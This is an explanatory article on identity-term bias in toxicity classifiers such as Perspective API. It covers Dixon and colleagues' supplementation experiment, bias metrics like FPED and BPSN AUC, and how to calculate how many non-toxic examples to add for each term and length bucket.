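# Adding non-toxic examples with identity terms to reduce bias in toxicity classifiers

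## Why toxicity classifiers flag neutral mentions of identity groups

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive or to drive people out of a discussion. News sites and social platforms use these models to sort, hold back or delete comments, since human moderators cannot check them all. The best-known is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that it received 500 million requests a day in 2021. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the date the service will end.

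Toxicity classifiers have a long-known tendency to give high scores to harmless sentences that mention certain groups. Vasserman's 2019 slides on Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*, list some that a naively trained model got wrong. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 out of 1, and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. Her example of a real insult, which called the reader an idiot, scored 0.9.

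Identity terms are words that name a demographic group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". A classifier has identity-term bias if it performs better on texts with some of these terms than on texts with others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy now known as supplementation. They added new non-toxic texts containing identity terms to the training data, which reduced the bias and left overall performance almost unchanged. They changed the training data because the bias comes mostly from the mix of comments that the model learns from.

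### How a classifier learns from labelled comments

Toxicity classifiers are trained on human judgments. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) drew about 116,000 comments from a set of 63 million on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They paid at least ten crowd workers per comment to judge whether it contained a personal attack. The workers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their answers can be combined into a yes-or-no label by majority vote or into a fraction, so that a comment that seven of ten workers called an attack is labeled 0.7.

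Dixon and colleagues also used talk page comments, but they asked raters a wider question, whether a comment was toxic, meaning "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The labeled set had 127,820 comments for training and 31,866 for testing.

The model then produces a score for each training comment, and the training procedure compares the score with the label. Wulczyn and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss for this comparison. For a comment with label y (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and score q, the loss is

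−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)].

The loss is close to zero when the score is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the score nears the wrong end of the scale. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all the comments. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so a correct score gets a low loss even when it rests on a bad reason.

A website picks a threshold to turn scores into decisions. A harmless text that scores above it is a false positive, and a toxic text that scores below it is a false negative. Hartmann and colleagues call these results over-moderation, which silences people who did nothing wrong, and under-moderation, which leaves the targets of abuse exposed to it. Dixon and colleagues illustrated the problem with the sentence "I am a gay man", which is a false positive on any website where it scores above the threshold.

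### The imbalance in the Wikipedia data

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms and measured how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) used the same dataset to calculate each term's toxic rate, the share of comments containing the term that raters had labelled toxic. The rate was 57.4% for the 868 comments containing "gay", compared with 9.6% for all 159,686 comments in the dataset. The rate for "gay" was therefore about six times the overall rate, which agrees with the earlier count.

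| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Toxic rate for the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 57.4% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | about 9% |

The shares in the table come from Dixon and colleagues. The toxic rates come from Zhang and colleagues, except the rate for "atheist", which follows from its two shares.

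The spread is wide. "Atheist" is about as common in toxic comments as anywhere else, so the imbalance does not attach to identity terms as such, or even to every term that people argue about. "Black" lies only a little above the average. Part of the reason may be that the word is also an ordinary colour, which would add harmless uses that have nothing to do with people. (Dixon and colleagues themselves name "black" and "white" as hard cases for any method that works word by word.)

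This bias can arise even if the raters label every comment correctly. A comment that uses "gay" to insult someone is toxic, and it should be labeled that way. But the dataset has too few non-toxic comments that use the word in its ordinary, descriptive sense.

### From an imbalance to a rule about a word

It helps to begin with a model much cruder than any real one, whose only input is whether a comment contains "gay". It must give the same score q to all 868 comments that do. Its average loss on them is

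−[0.574 log q + 0.426 log(1 − q)],

and this is lowest when q equals 0.574, the toxic rate itself. All other comments get a score of about 0.09. With the threshold at 0.5, the crude model flags every comment that contains the word, including the roughly 370 harmless ones, and by the standard of its training it has done as well as it can. In terms of odds, the presence of "gay" makes a toxic label about thirteen times more likely. For "black" the same calculation gives a factor of 1.4, far too little to push an otherwise unremarkable comment over the line.

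Real classifiers use the whole comment. Dixon and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which respond to patterns of neighbouring words and so can learn to treat "I am a gay man" differently from an insult. Whether they learn this depends on how much it reduces their error on the training data.

Roughly 500 toxic comments in the training data contain "gay". Whenever the classifier scores one of them too low, training raises the weights of the features in that comment. Swear words and threats get some of that increase, but they vary from comment to comment, while "gay" appears in all of them, so the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a strong signal of toxicity.

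During training, only harmless comments that contain the word and score too high can weaken the model's association between the word and toxicity. The dataset has about 370 harmless comments with the word out of nearly 160,000 comments, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose less than a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy. Their corrective effect is even weaker than this suggests, because some contain other evidence of harmlessness, such as a long discussion of sources, and the model can score those correctly while keeping the association. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a brief statement about oneself resembles them in both length and vocabulary and contains little other evidence for the model to use.

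A classifier would have to learn to distinguish mentioning a group from insulting it, and doing so would hardly reduce its loss. Dixon and colleagues write that with too little data the model "has no error signal that would require these distinctions", and it overgeneralises. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on biased data judged even a plainly cheerful sentence, "She makes me happy to be gay", to be abusive.

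Ordinary testing does little to expose the problem. Developers usually take the test set from the same dataset as the training data, so it has the same imbalance, and a rule that equates "gay" with toxicity improves accuracy there too. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page for developers, describes how this happened with Perspective. The model did well on its test data, and Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels for accuracy, yet users still found harmless comments with identity terms getting high scores. A second audit found that most training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. The public Wikipedia data is less extreme. In that dataset, more than half of the comments containing "gay" are labeled toxic, but only 21.6% of those containing "Mexican" are.

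Later systems make similar errors. In 2024 tests, Hartmann and colleagues found that five commercial moderation services frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared seven filtering systems on sentences that at least one filter had caught. Four of the seven flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. However, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four large language models and found that most gaps in false positives disappeared when the wording was identical, though two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often.

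### How the search for abuse skews the sample

Part of the imbalance exists in what people write, because those who attack a group tend to name it, and some groups attract far more attacks than others. The way researchers collect their data makes the imbalance much worse.

Abuse is rare, so a random sample of comments contains very few examples of it to train on. Wulczyn and colleagues labelled a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia talk page comments, and only 0.9%, or about 340, were personal attacks. They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, so attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set. Over 97% of those attacks come from the blocked users.

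A rough calculation suggests how this kind of enrichment affects a single word. Suppose that "gay" stayed as common among toxic comments, and as common among harmless ones, as it is in the dataset of Dixon and colleagues, but that only 0.9% of all comments were toxic, matching the share of attacks in the random sample. The toxic rate for comments containing "gay" would then be about 10% instead of 57.4%. The word would still multiply the odds of toxicity by thirteen, but nine in ten comments containing it would be harmless, and the crude one-word model from above would let them all through. The figure is only a rough guide, because toxicity is a broader category than personal attack and blocked users' harmless comments may differ from other people's. Still, the calculation strongly suggests that the link between word and label existed before the enrichment, and that the enrichment made toxic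 uses the majority.

Wulczyn and colleagues at least selected by user, whereas many other datasets begin with a word search. In their 2022 survey of the field, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues note that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets and describe two common shortcuts for finding them. In boosted random sampling, researchers label a random sample and then use keywords or user names from it to find more posts. In topic-biased sampling, they start from a list of hateful words and of topics known to draw abuse. Either way, hostile posts about a group are likely to match the search, while most of what its members write about their lives never enters the dataset.

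Training data can be very lopsided. In one widely used Twitter dataset, according to Garg and colleagues, two people wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one person wrote about 99% of the racist ones. When researchers removed the words most closely tied to the toxic label from that dataset, classification performance dropped considerably, which suggests that the classifiers had relied heavily on those words. Hartmann and colleagues found that in HateXplain, another dataset of human-written posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can label most of these sentences correctly by treating the term itself as a sign of hate speech.

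### Bias in the model and unfairness in its use

Dixon and colleagues distinguish intended from unintended bias. They point out that every classifier has an intended bias, such as a toxicity model's preference for harmless comments over toxic ones. A model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments about some groups than on comments about others. For their experiments, they narrow this definition to comments that contain particular identity terms. The definition concerns the words in a comment rather than the identity of its writer, partly because information about writers is often unavailable.

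They distinguish bias from unfairness, which they define as a harmful effect on people, especially when it means treating individuals differently. Whether a biased model is also unfair depends on how people use its scores. Their example is a model that scores comments containing "gay" above the threshold whether or not the comments are toxic.

If a website uses the model to remove everything above the threshold, it becomes harder to discuss any subject where the word would naturally come up, and the people who lose out are those who want to write such comments. If the website instead has moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the harm changes sides. Comments with "gay" get their review first and appear earlier, so the people at a disadvantage are those who write without the word. And if moderators review comments in groups and publish each batch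 all at once, the bias may have no unfair effect on authors at all. (This last case does assume that the moderators make up their own minds and do not simply follow the score.)

Jigsaw discourages fully automatic moderation, but Hartmann and colleagues observe that a blog with few resources could set a threshold and let the software act on it. Every false positive would then directly affect the person who wrote the comment. The supplier of a general-purpose classifier has little control over how customers use it. Dixon and colleagues therefore try to reduce bias in the model itself, expecting this to improve fairness across many applications.

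## The original Wikipedia experiment and its measurements

Dixon and colleagues presented their experiment at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. They trained the same convolutional neural network on three versions of the training data. The baseline version contained only the 127,820 labelled talk page comments. The supplemented version added 4,620 snippets of Wikipedia articles. The researchers assumed these snippets were non-toxic and chose them to correct the imbalance for the identity terms where it was greatest. The control version instead added 4,620 randomly chosen article snippets to the comments.

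The experiment needs the random control because adding 4,620 texts changes more than the balance of identity terms. It also enlarges the training data by 3.6%, lowers the overall toxic rate from 9.6% to about 9.3% because all the snippets count as harmless, and adds edited, encyclopedic prose. Any of these changes might lower the scores of harmless sentences, whatever words the snippets contain. The control model's training data has all three changes, so any advantage of the supplemented model over it should come from the choice of snippets.

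However, the researchers matched the chosen snippets to the imbalance in both terms and length, and they describe the control snippets only as randomly selected. The comparison therefore cannot show how much matching on terms and matching on length each contributed.

Neural networks vary from one training run to the next, even on identical data. Dixon and colleagues trained each version ten times, for a total of thirty models, and plotted each run's result as a separate point.

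### The two test sets

The experiment evaluated each model on two test sets. The general test set, made up of the held-out talk page comments, shows whether a change in the training data has worsened performance on ordinary comments.

The researchers built a template test set to measure the bias, which mostly doesn't show up in those comments. They wrote short sentence frames with a gap and filled each gap with every identity term in turn. One harmless frame is "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and one toxic frame is "___ people are gross and universally terrible". Another toxic frame starts as a plain self-description and then insults the reader, so the abuse has nothing to do with the group. The full set has 77,000 sentences, about 1,500 for each of 50 terms. Half of the full set is toxic.

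The sentences in the template test set differ only in the identity term, whereas real comments about different groups differ in many ways at once. If a model makes more errors on the sentences with "gay" than on those with "Canadian", the difference must come from how it treats the word. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) applies the method to gender, with pairs such as "He is happy" and "She is happy".

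### AUC and the equality differences

Dixon and colleagues illustrate their measurements with words for height. The scores below are invented examples from an imaginary model that scores texts containing "short" too high.

| Term | Scores of two harmless texts | Scores of two toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| tall | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| short | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.9 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Pairing each of the four toxic texts with each of the four harmless ones gives sixteen pairs. The model scores the toxic text higher in fifteen of them. In the other pair, the harmless "short" text scores 0.6 and the toxic "tall" text scores 0.5. The AUC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random scoring would give about 0.5.

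AUC needs no threshold, so it suits a service whose customers each choose their own, but it detects bias poorly. An AUC of 0.94 does not show which term is causing errors, or whether the errors are related to terms at all. Computing AUC separately for each term is worse. The model ranks the texts perfectly within the "tall" group and within the "short" group, so both groups get an AUC of 1 and the bias is hidden.

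The equality differences compare error rates instead. Let FPR be the false positive rate on the whole template test set, meaning the share of harmless sentences that the model flags, and let FPRₜ be the same rate for the sentences with term t. FNR and FNRₜ are the corresponding shares of toxic sentences that the model misses. Then

FPED = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

where the sums run over all the terms. Suppose the threshold in the toy example is 0.45. The model flags neither of the harmless "tall" texts and one of the two harmless "short" texts, so the rates are 0 and 0.5, and the overall rate is 0.25. FPED is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The model catches every toxic text, so FNED is 0.

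At a threshold of 0.65, the model no longer flags any harmless text, and FPED drops to 0. But it misses the toxic "tall" text, which scores 0.5, and FNED rises to 0.5. The same skew in the model's scores leads to over-moderation of one group at one threshold and under-protection of the other group at a slightly higher one.

The choice of threshold matters a good deal. Dixon and colleagues used the equal error rate threshold, where a model's false positive and false negative rates are equal. They computed it separately for each model on the general test set, then applied it to the templates.

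Zhang and colleagues point out that a model gets a perfect score of zero on both FPED and FNED if it gives every text the same answer. A model that calls everything harmless, for example, is useless, but its false positive rate is 0 and its false negative rate is 1 for every term, so there are no gaps to add up. A low FPED or FNED is therefore a good sign only if the model also has a reasonably high AUC.

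### The results

The AUC figures below are averages over the ten runs of each model.

| Measure | Baseline | Random control | Supplemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, general test set | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template test set | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

Adding the non-toxic examples lowered AUC on ordinary comments by only 0.001. On the templates, the share of pairs in which the classifier scored a non-toxic comment above a toxic one fell from 4.8% to 4.0%. The false positive equality difference (FPED) fell by 29% and the false negative equality difference (FNED) by 16%.

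The random snippets had no such effect. The control model did slightly worse than the baseline on all four measures, with an FPED about 5% higher. So small a decline is hard to interpret, since Dixon and colleagues report no significance tests. The result does at least rule out the idea that any harmless article text would have had the same effect.

The drop in FNED is more surprising than the drop in FPED, because all the added texts were harmless and training on many harmless uses of "gay" might have led the model to miss insults containing the word. The researchers checked for this and found no increase in the variation of false negative rates between terms. However, FNED only compares the terms with one another, so it would not change if the model missed more abuse against every group by the same amount. The higher template AUC is some evidence against this, because a model that had simply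 lowered its toxicity scores for all the template sentences would be unlikely to rank them better.

Some bias remained in the supplemented model. Its plotted false positive rates vary less from term to term than those of the other two models, but they still vary, and the researchers acknowledge room for improvement.

The equality differences in the table seem too large for a single model. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the sum over 50 terms cannot exceed 50, and a single model cannot have an FPED of 74. The limit falls to 25 when every term has the same number of sentences, because the overall rate is then the average of the terms' rates, and the sum is greatest when half the terms have a rate of 0 and half a rate of 1. The published figures appear to be sums over all ten runs. Zhang and colleagues reprint them divided by ten, as 7.413 and 5.294 for FPED and 3.673 and 3.073 for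 FNED.

Dividing by the number of terms as well gives the average distance between a term's error rate and the overall rate. For false positives, this distance was about 15 percentage points in the baseline model and about 11 in the supplemented model. For false negatives, it fell from about 7 points to about 6.

The original definitions include no such division. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and rewrote their bias metrics in a common form, which shows that FPED and FNED are sums while several other metrics are averages over groups. Comparing sums from different studies can therefore be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier for sexist tweets on templates with two genders, its FPED was 0.147. The Wikipedia baseline's FPED of 7.413 is fifty times as large, but its average gap per group is only about twice as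 large.

### Pinned AUC and the measures that replaced it

Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure that needed no threshold and still identified the term with the problem, so they proposed pinned AUC. For each term, they mixed a sample of texts containing the term with an equally large sample from the whole test set, and computed the AUC of the mixture. If a classifier scores texts with one term too high, non-toxic texts containing that term can rank above toxic texts from the rest of the mixture, which lowers the AUC. In their simulated example, the AUC within each of the groups "tall", "average" and "short" was 0.93, which did not reveal the bias. The pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" but 0.79 for "short".

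They summarised the Wikipedia models by adding up the differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC. The sum was 6.37 for the baseline, 6.84 for the control and 4.07 for the supplemented model, which is 36% below the baseline. Supplementation therefore made the scores themselves more even across terms, and the gains in FPED and FNED were not just due to the choice of threshold.

A year later the same team withdrew its support for the measure. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that it works only if every term has the same proportion of toxic texts. To see why, write T for the texts with the term and B for the background sample, with a minus sign for harmless texts and a plus sign for toxic ones. Pinned AUC is then a weighted average of four simpler AUCs:

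pinned AUC = w₁ AUC(B⁻, B⁺) + w₂ AUC(T⁻, T⁺) + w₃ AUC(B⁻, T⁺) + w₄ AUC(T⁻, B⁺)

Each weight is the share of all toxic–harmless pairs in that combination. False positives for the term show up in AUC(T⁻, B⁺), which compares harmless texts containing the term with toxic background texts. If half of the texts are toxic everywhere, each weight is a quarter. But if the test set contains few harmless texts with the term, w₄ and the evidence of false positives both shrink.

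Borkan and colleagues demonstrated this on the first public version of Perspective's toxicity model. They randomly deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template test set, repeating this 100 times. By their formula, this lowers w₄ from 0.25 to about 0.17. The average pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the model looked less biased even though it had not changed. The 2018 pinned AUC results still hold on the templates, because every term has the same balance of toxic and harmless sentences by design. On real comments, pinned AUC is inflated most for terms with the smallest share of harmless uses. These are also the terms with the worst bias, because the shortage of harmless uses causes it.

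The remedy was to stop averaging. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed reporting three of the components separately, with the background now limited to texts outside the group in question:

- Subgroup AUC is AUC(T⁻, T⁺). A low value means that the model cannot tell toxic from harmless texts within the group.
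- BPSN AUC, for "background positive, subgroup negative", is AUC(T⁻, B⁺). A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC, for "background negative, subgroup positive", is AUC(B⁻, T⁺). A low value warns of false negatives for the group.

In the toy example, "short" has subgroup and BNSP AUCs of 1. Its BPSN AUC is 0.75 because one of the four pairs of a toxic "tall" text and a harmless "short" text is in the wrong order. Together, the three numbers show that harmless texts with "short" score too high.

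*Nuanced Metrics* applies these measures to two versions of Perspective's model on the template test set. Version 1 was the original, and Jigsaw built version 6 with supplementation.

| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 → 6 | BPSN AUC, version 1 → 6 | BNSP AUC, version 1 → 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.43 → 0.91 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| gay | 0.98 → 1.0 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| lesbian | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
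| transgender | 0.99 → 1.0 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.0 |
| straight | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.94 → 0.98 |

The value of 0.43 for "homosexual" means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model could still reliably tell insults from neutral statements among sentences that all contained the word, but it scored the whole group too high. "Straight" had a milder problem in the opposite direction, as toxic sentences containing it scored slightly too low.

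The improvement by version 6 is large, but it is weaker evidence for supplementation than the 2018 experiment because the comparison has no random control and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Another measure in the same paper, the negative average equality gap, compares harmless texts only with other harmless texts. It equals 0.5 minus the probability that a harmless text without the term outscores a harmless text with it, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the worst possible upward shift. For "gay", it only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. Even in version 6, a harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a harmless sentence without it in about 97% of pairs. Jigsaw had lowered the scores of most of these sentences below those of the toxic ones, which is what matters to a website with a sensible threshold. But moderators who review sentences from the highest score down would still see them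 before other harmless sentences.

### What short templates show about real comments

Nearly all of these numbers rest on the templates. Their labels are correct by construction, and they isolate the effect of a word. But the 77,000 sentences use 50 terms in only about 1,500 different frames, all of them short and blunt. They include no comments that quote an insult in order to object to it, and no long discussions of subjects such as a marriage law. The templates also cover only the terms on the list.

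The wording of the templates can also affect measured bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning and measured bias again on four tasks. The changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. Those extremes come from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and models that fill in missing words, so the effect on toxicity scores could be smaller. The finding is still a reason to trust the comparison between Dixon's three models, which all scored the same sentences, more than the exact size of any gap.

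To find out how the templates relate to real discussion, Borkan and colleagues assembled 1.8 million online forum comments rated for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, raters also noted which groups the comment referred to. They caught phrases that a word list would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". As on Wikipedia, toxicity was unevenly distributed. Raters judged 28.4% of the comments about homosexuality toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments.

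The real comments revealed more bias than the templates did, with lower AUCs and more variation between groups, but the groups with the worst results were broadly the same in both tests. So the templates seem fairly reliable for identifying which groups are affected, but they seem to understate how serious the bias is. Part of the difference may be because the real comments are harder to classify and their labels are less certain.

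The real comments also showed that an evaluation based only on short templates would have overstated the overall improvement. Among comments of fewer than 100 characters, version 6 beat version 1 for most groups and on most measures. Among comments of all lengths there was much less change, and *Nuanced Metrics* suggests that the mitigation may not have carried over to longer comments. A more benign reading is that the mitigation brought the bias in short comments down to roughly the level found elsewhere, since version 1 had been most biased on short comments and Jigsaw had added most of its new examples there.

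The classifier did not improve on comments about Black and Asian people, even short ones. Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. This suggests that the model did not learn a general lesson about identity terms, which fits the explanation that the bias comes from the balance of examples for each particular word.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw used this research in Perspective API, which is closing at the end of 2026. According to the closure notice, the reason is lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind now that AI has advanced. The notice offers users no direct help with moving to another tool.

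Researchers are also losing Perspective API as a measuring tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. Eighteen are critiques, and 83 mainly evaluate Perspective as a classifier. The other 140 use its scores for other purposes: 50 to measure behaviour in online discussions, 61 to test the output of language models, and 29 to filter training text for language models.

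The reviewers think this reliance was a mistake, partly because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, so scores from different years are not comparable. They cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored a popular collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A finding about identity-term bias in Perspective therefore applies to the version that was running at the time.

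Perspective's errors are also hard to notice when developers use it both to filter a language model's training text and to grade the finished model. The filter removes any harmless writing about gay people that Perspective wrongly flags, and the grade doesn't reveal the loss because it contains the same error. Hartmann and colleagues also complain that Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or how it chose the comments they rated, so outsiders can measure a disparity between groups but not trace its cause. They concede that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about them, including the identity-term bias itself, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

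The open alternatives have not solved the problem yet. Detoxify, the most widely used, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve part of the service. Researchers will be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but after it closes, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to run a new set of templates through it. The Wikipedia experiment is easier to reproduce because Dixon and colleagues published their code and data, and Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network two years later.

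## How many examples to add for each term, label and length

To apply supplementation to a dataset, a developer has to work out how many harmless texts each identity term lacks. The rule that Dixon and colleagues used amounts to five steps:

1. Choose the identity terms to balance.
2. Sort the comments into length buckets, which are ranges of text length such as "under 100 characters".
3. For each term and each bucket, count the toxic comments (T) and the non-toxic comments (N) that contain the term.
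4. Set a target toxic rate p, based on the toxic rate of the whole dataset.
5. Add A new non-toxic texts of that length that contain the term, where

A = T(1 − p)/p − N.

After adding A harmless comments, T of the T + N + A comments with the term are toxic. Setting the toxic rate T/(T + N + A) equal to the target rate p and solving for A gives A = T(1 − p)/p − N. The term T(1 − p)/p is the number of harmless comments needed to offset T toxic ones at the target rate, and subtracting N accounts for those already in the dataset. If A is negative, the dataset already has enough harmless comments with the identity term.

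Zhang and colleagues' published counts for "gay" illustrate the calculation, ignoring length for now. Of the 868 comments containing the word, 57.4% are toxic, so 498 are toxic and 370 are harmless. A target of 9.6% toxic requires 0.904/0.096, or about 9.4, harmless comments for each toxic one. That is about 4,690 harmless comments in total, so 4,320 must be added to the existing 370. Five in six of the comments containing "gay" would then be new.

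Those counts cover all 159,686 labelled comments, but the original training set had only 127,820, about 80% as many. If "gay" was equally common and equally toxic in that set, it needed about 3,460 additions. That is three quarters of the 4,620 snippets Dixon and colleagues added for all terms. They published no breakdown by term, but their total is about the size the formula gives.

The same calculation for the other terms in Zhang's list gives much smaller numbers. The table uses the full dataset and rounds the additions to the nearest ten.

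| Term | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | Toxic rate | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 498 | 370 | 57.4% | 4,320 |
| homosexual | 69 | 133 | 34.4% | 520 |
| black | 147 | 976 | 13.1% | 410 |
| Mexican | 25 | 91 | 21.6% | 140 |
| blind | 38 | 219 | 14.8% | 140 |

"Black" appears more than five times as often as "homosexual", so it needs almost as many additions even though its toxic rate is much closer to the average. The number of additions is therefore a poor guide to how biased a model will be about a term.

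The number of additions depends heavily on the target p. If p equals the overall rate, the word alone no longer helps predict the label, and the crude one-word model described earlier would give comments with "gay" a score of 0.096, the same as all other comments. A higher target requires fewer additions but leaves part of the association in place. "Gay" needs about 1,620 additions at a target of 20% and only 128 at 50%, the flat target in a later test at Twitter. At 50%, though, the odds of a toxic label in this dataset would still be about nine times as high for comments with the word as for comments in general.

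### Why the count goes by length

Toxic comments tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues write that their convolutional networks were sensitive to length. They found it "especially important" to balance the data by length, though they published no results for a model trained without length balancing.

To illustrate the danger, suppose that among the 868 comments, the short ones containing "gay" are mostly insults and the long ones are mostly discussions.

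| Length | Toxic | Non-toxic | Toxic rate | Toxic rate after adding 4,320 long texts | Additions needed to reach 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 400 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 3,667 |
| Long | 98 | 270 | 27% | 2% | 653 |

If a developer ignored length and added 4,320 long passages, the toxic rate for "gay" would fall to 9.6%, but four in five short comments with the word would still be toxic. A network that responds to length could learn to treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity in short texts and of non-toxicity in long ones, and it would then keep flagging "I am a gay man". Balancing each length bucket separately requires the same total number of new texts, with 85% of them in the short bucket.

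The paper's target for the balance, "the prior distribution for the overall dataset, at each length bucket", is ambiguous. It could mean a single rate of 9.6% for every bucket, as in the table, or a separate target for each bucket, equal to the toxic rate of all comments of that length.

The two versions can give quite different results. If 20% of all short comments and 5% of all long ones are toxic, and those rates are the targets, "gay" needs 1,500 short and about 1,590 long additions. The total falls to about 3,090, and slightly more than half of the new texts are long.

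Bucket-specific targets make more sense, because they leave the word "gay" uninformative about toxicity at every length. With a single target, 9.6% of short comments containing "gay" would be toxic, compared with 20% of all short comments. The word would become evidence that a short comment is non-toxic, which could lead the classifier to miss short insults that contain it. In long comments, the word would still be weak evidence of toxicity.

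Jigsaw's later description also supports this. According to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, the adjustment brought toxicity percentages for certain identity terms in short comments "in line with percentages for other words", which compares short comments containing an identity term with short comments containing other words.

The documentation of the released code, Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, describes a "deficit" of non-toxic comments for each term, split by comment length, which fits either version. The documentation refers readers to the Dataset_bias_analysis notebook for details, and anyone who wants to reproduce the 4,620 additions exactly should check the target there.

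Conversation AI also specifies that the random control snippets were roughly as long as the targeted ones. Length alone therefore cannot explain the improvement in the Wikipedia experiment, and the identity terms in the snippets mattered.

Developers also have to decide how wide to make the length buckets. Wide buckets can hide an imbalance like the one in the invented example, while narrow ones contain so few comments that the counts depend mostly on chance. Narrow buckets can also increase the total number of examples to add, because a surplus of harmless long comments cannot make up for a shortage of harmless short ones.

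### Which terms to balance

Dixon and colleagues chose their 51 terms by hand and added texts only for those with the most disproportionate distributions, but they did not state a cutoff. They hoped that later work would find the affected terms automatically or make a list unnecessary.

Omitting terms from the list can make mitigation less effective. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a different list-based method, which trains a classifier to rely less on 24 listed identity terms. The classifier detected misogynous tweets and was built on BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to many tasks. With the full list, its average subgroup AUC on template sentences was 0.78. Removing "woman" and "women" from the list lowered this to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 of a BERT classifier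 with no mitigation. Supplementation changes the training data rather than the training loss, so these numbers do not apply to it, but it depends on a list in the same way.

Attanasio and colleagues also searched for candidate terms by measuring how widely a trained model spreads its attention across the sentence when it processes each word. If the attention is narrow, the model has probably learned to judge that word without its context. In the misogyny data, the ten words with the narrowest attention included "girls" as well as "stupid" and several obscenities. A developer could use this ranking to spot neutral words missing from a handwritten list, although the researchers warn against treating the ranking as complete.

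Developers often use the same list of identity terms to choose training examples and to build the test. If a developer adds harmless texts with "gay" and then measures bias on template sentences with "gay", the improvement is weak evidence about terms missing from the list. Attanasio and colleagues call the advantage of using the same list "somewhat" unfair. A stricter test would leave some affected terms out of the additions and check whether the model still improved on them. The closest to this so far is Jigsaw's result for comments about Black and Asian people, which got no additions and did not improve.

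#### Rare terms

The formula is unreliable for rare terms. The shares that Dixon and colleagues published for "bisexual" imply that only about 38 comments in the training set contained the word, and that roughly one of them was toxic. The word needs no additions under the formula, but each further toxic comment would increase the number of harmless comments required by 9.4, so labeling a few comments differently could change the result.

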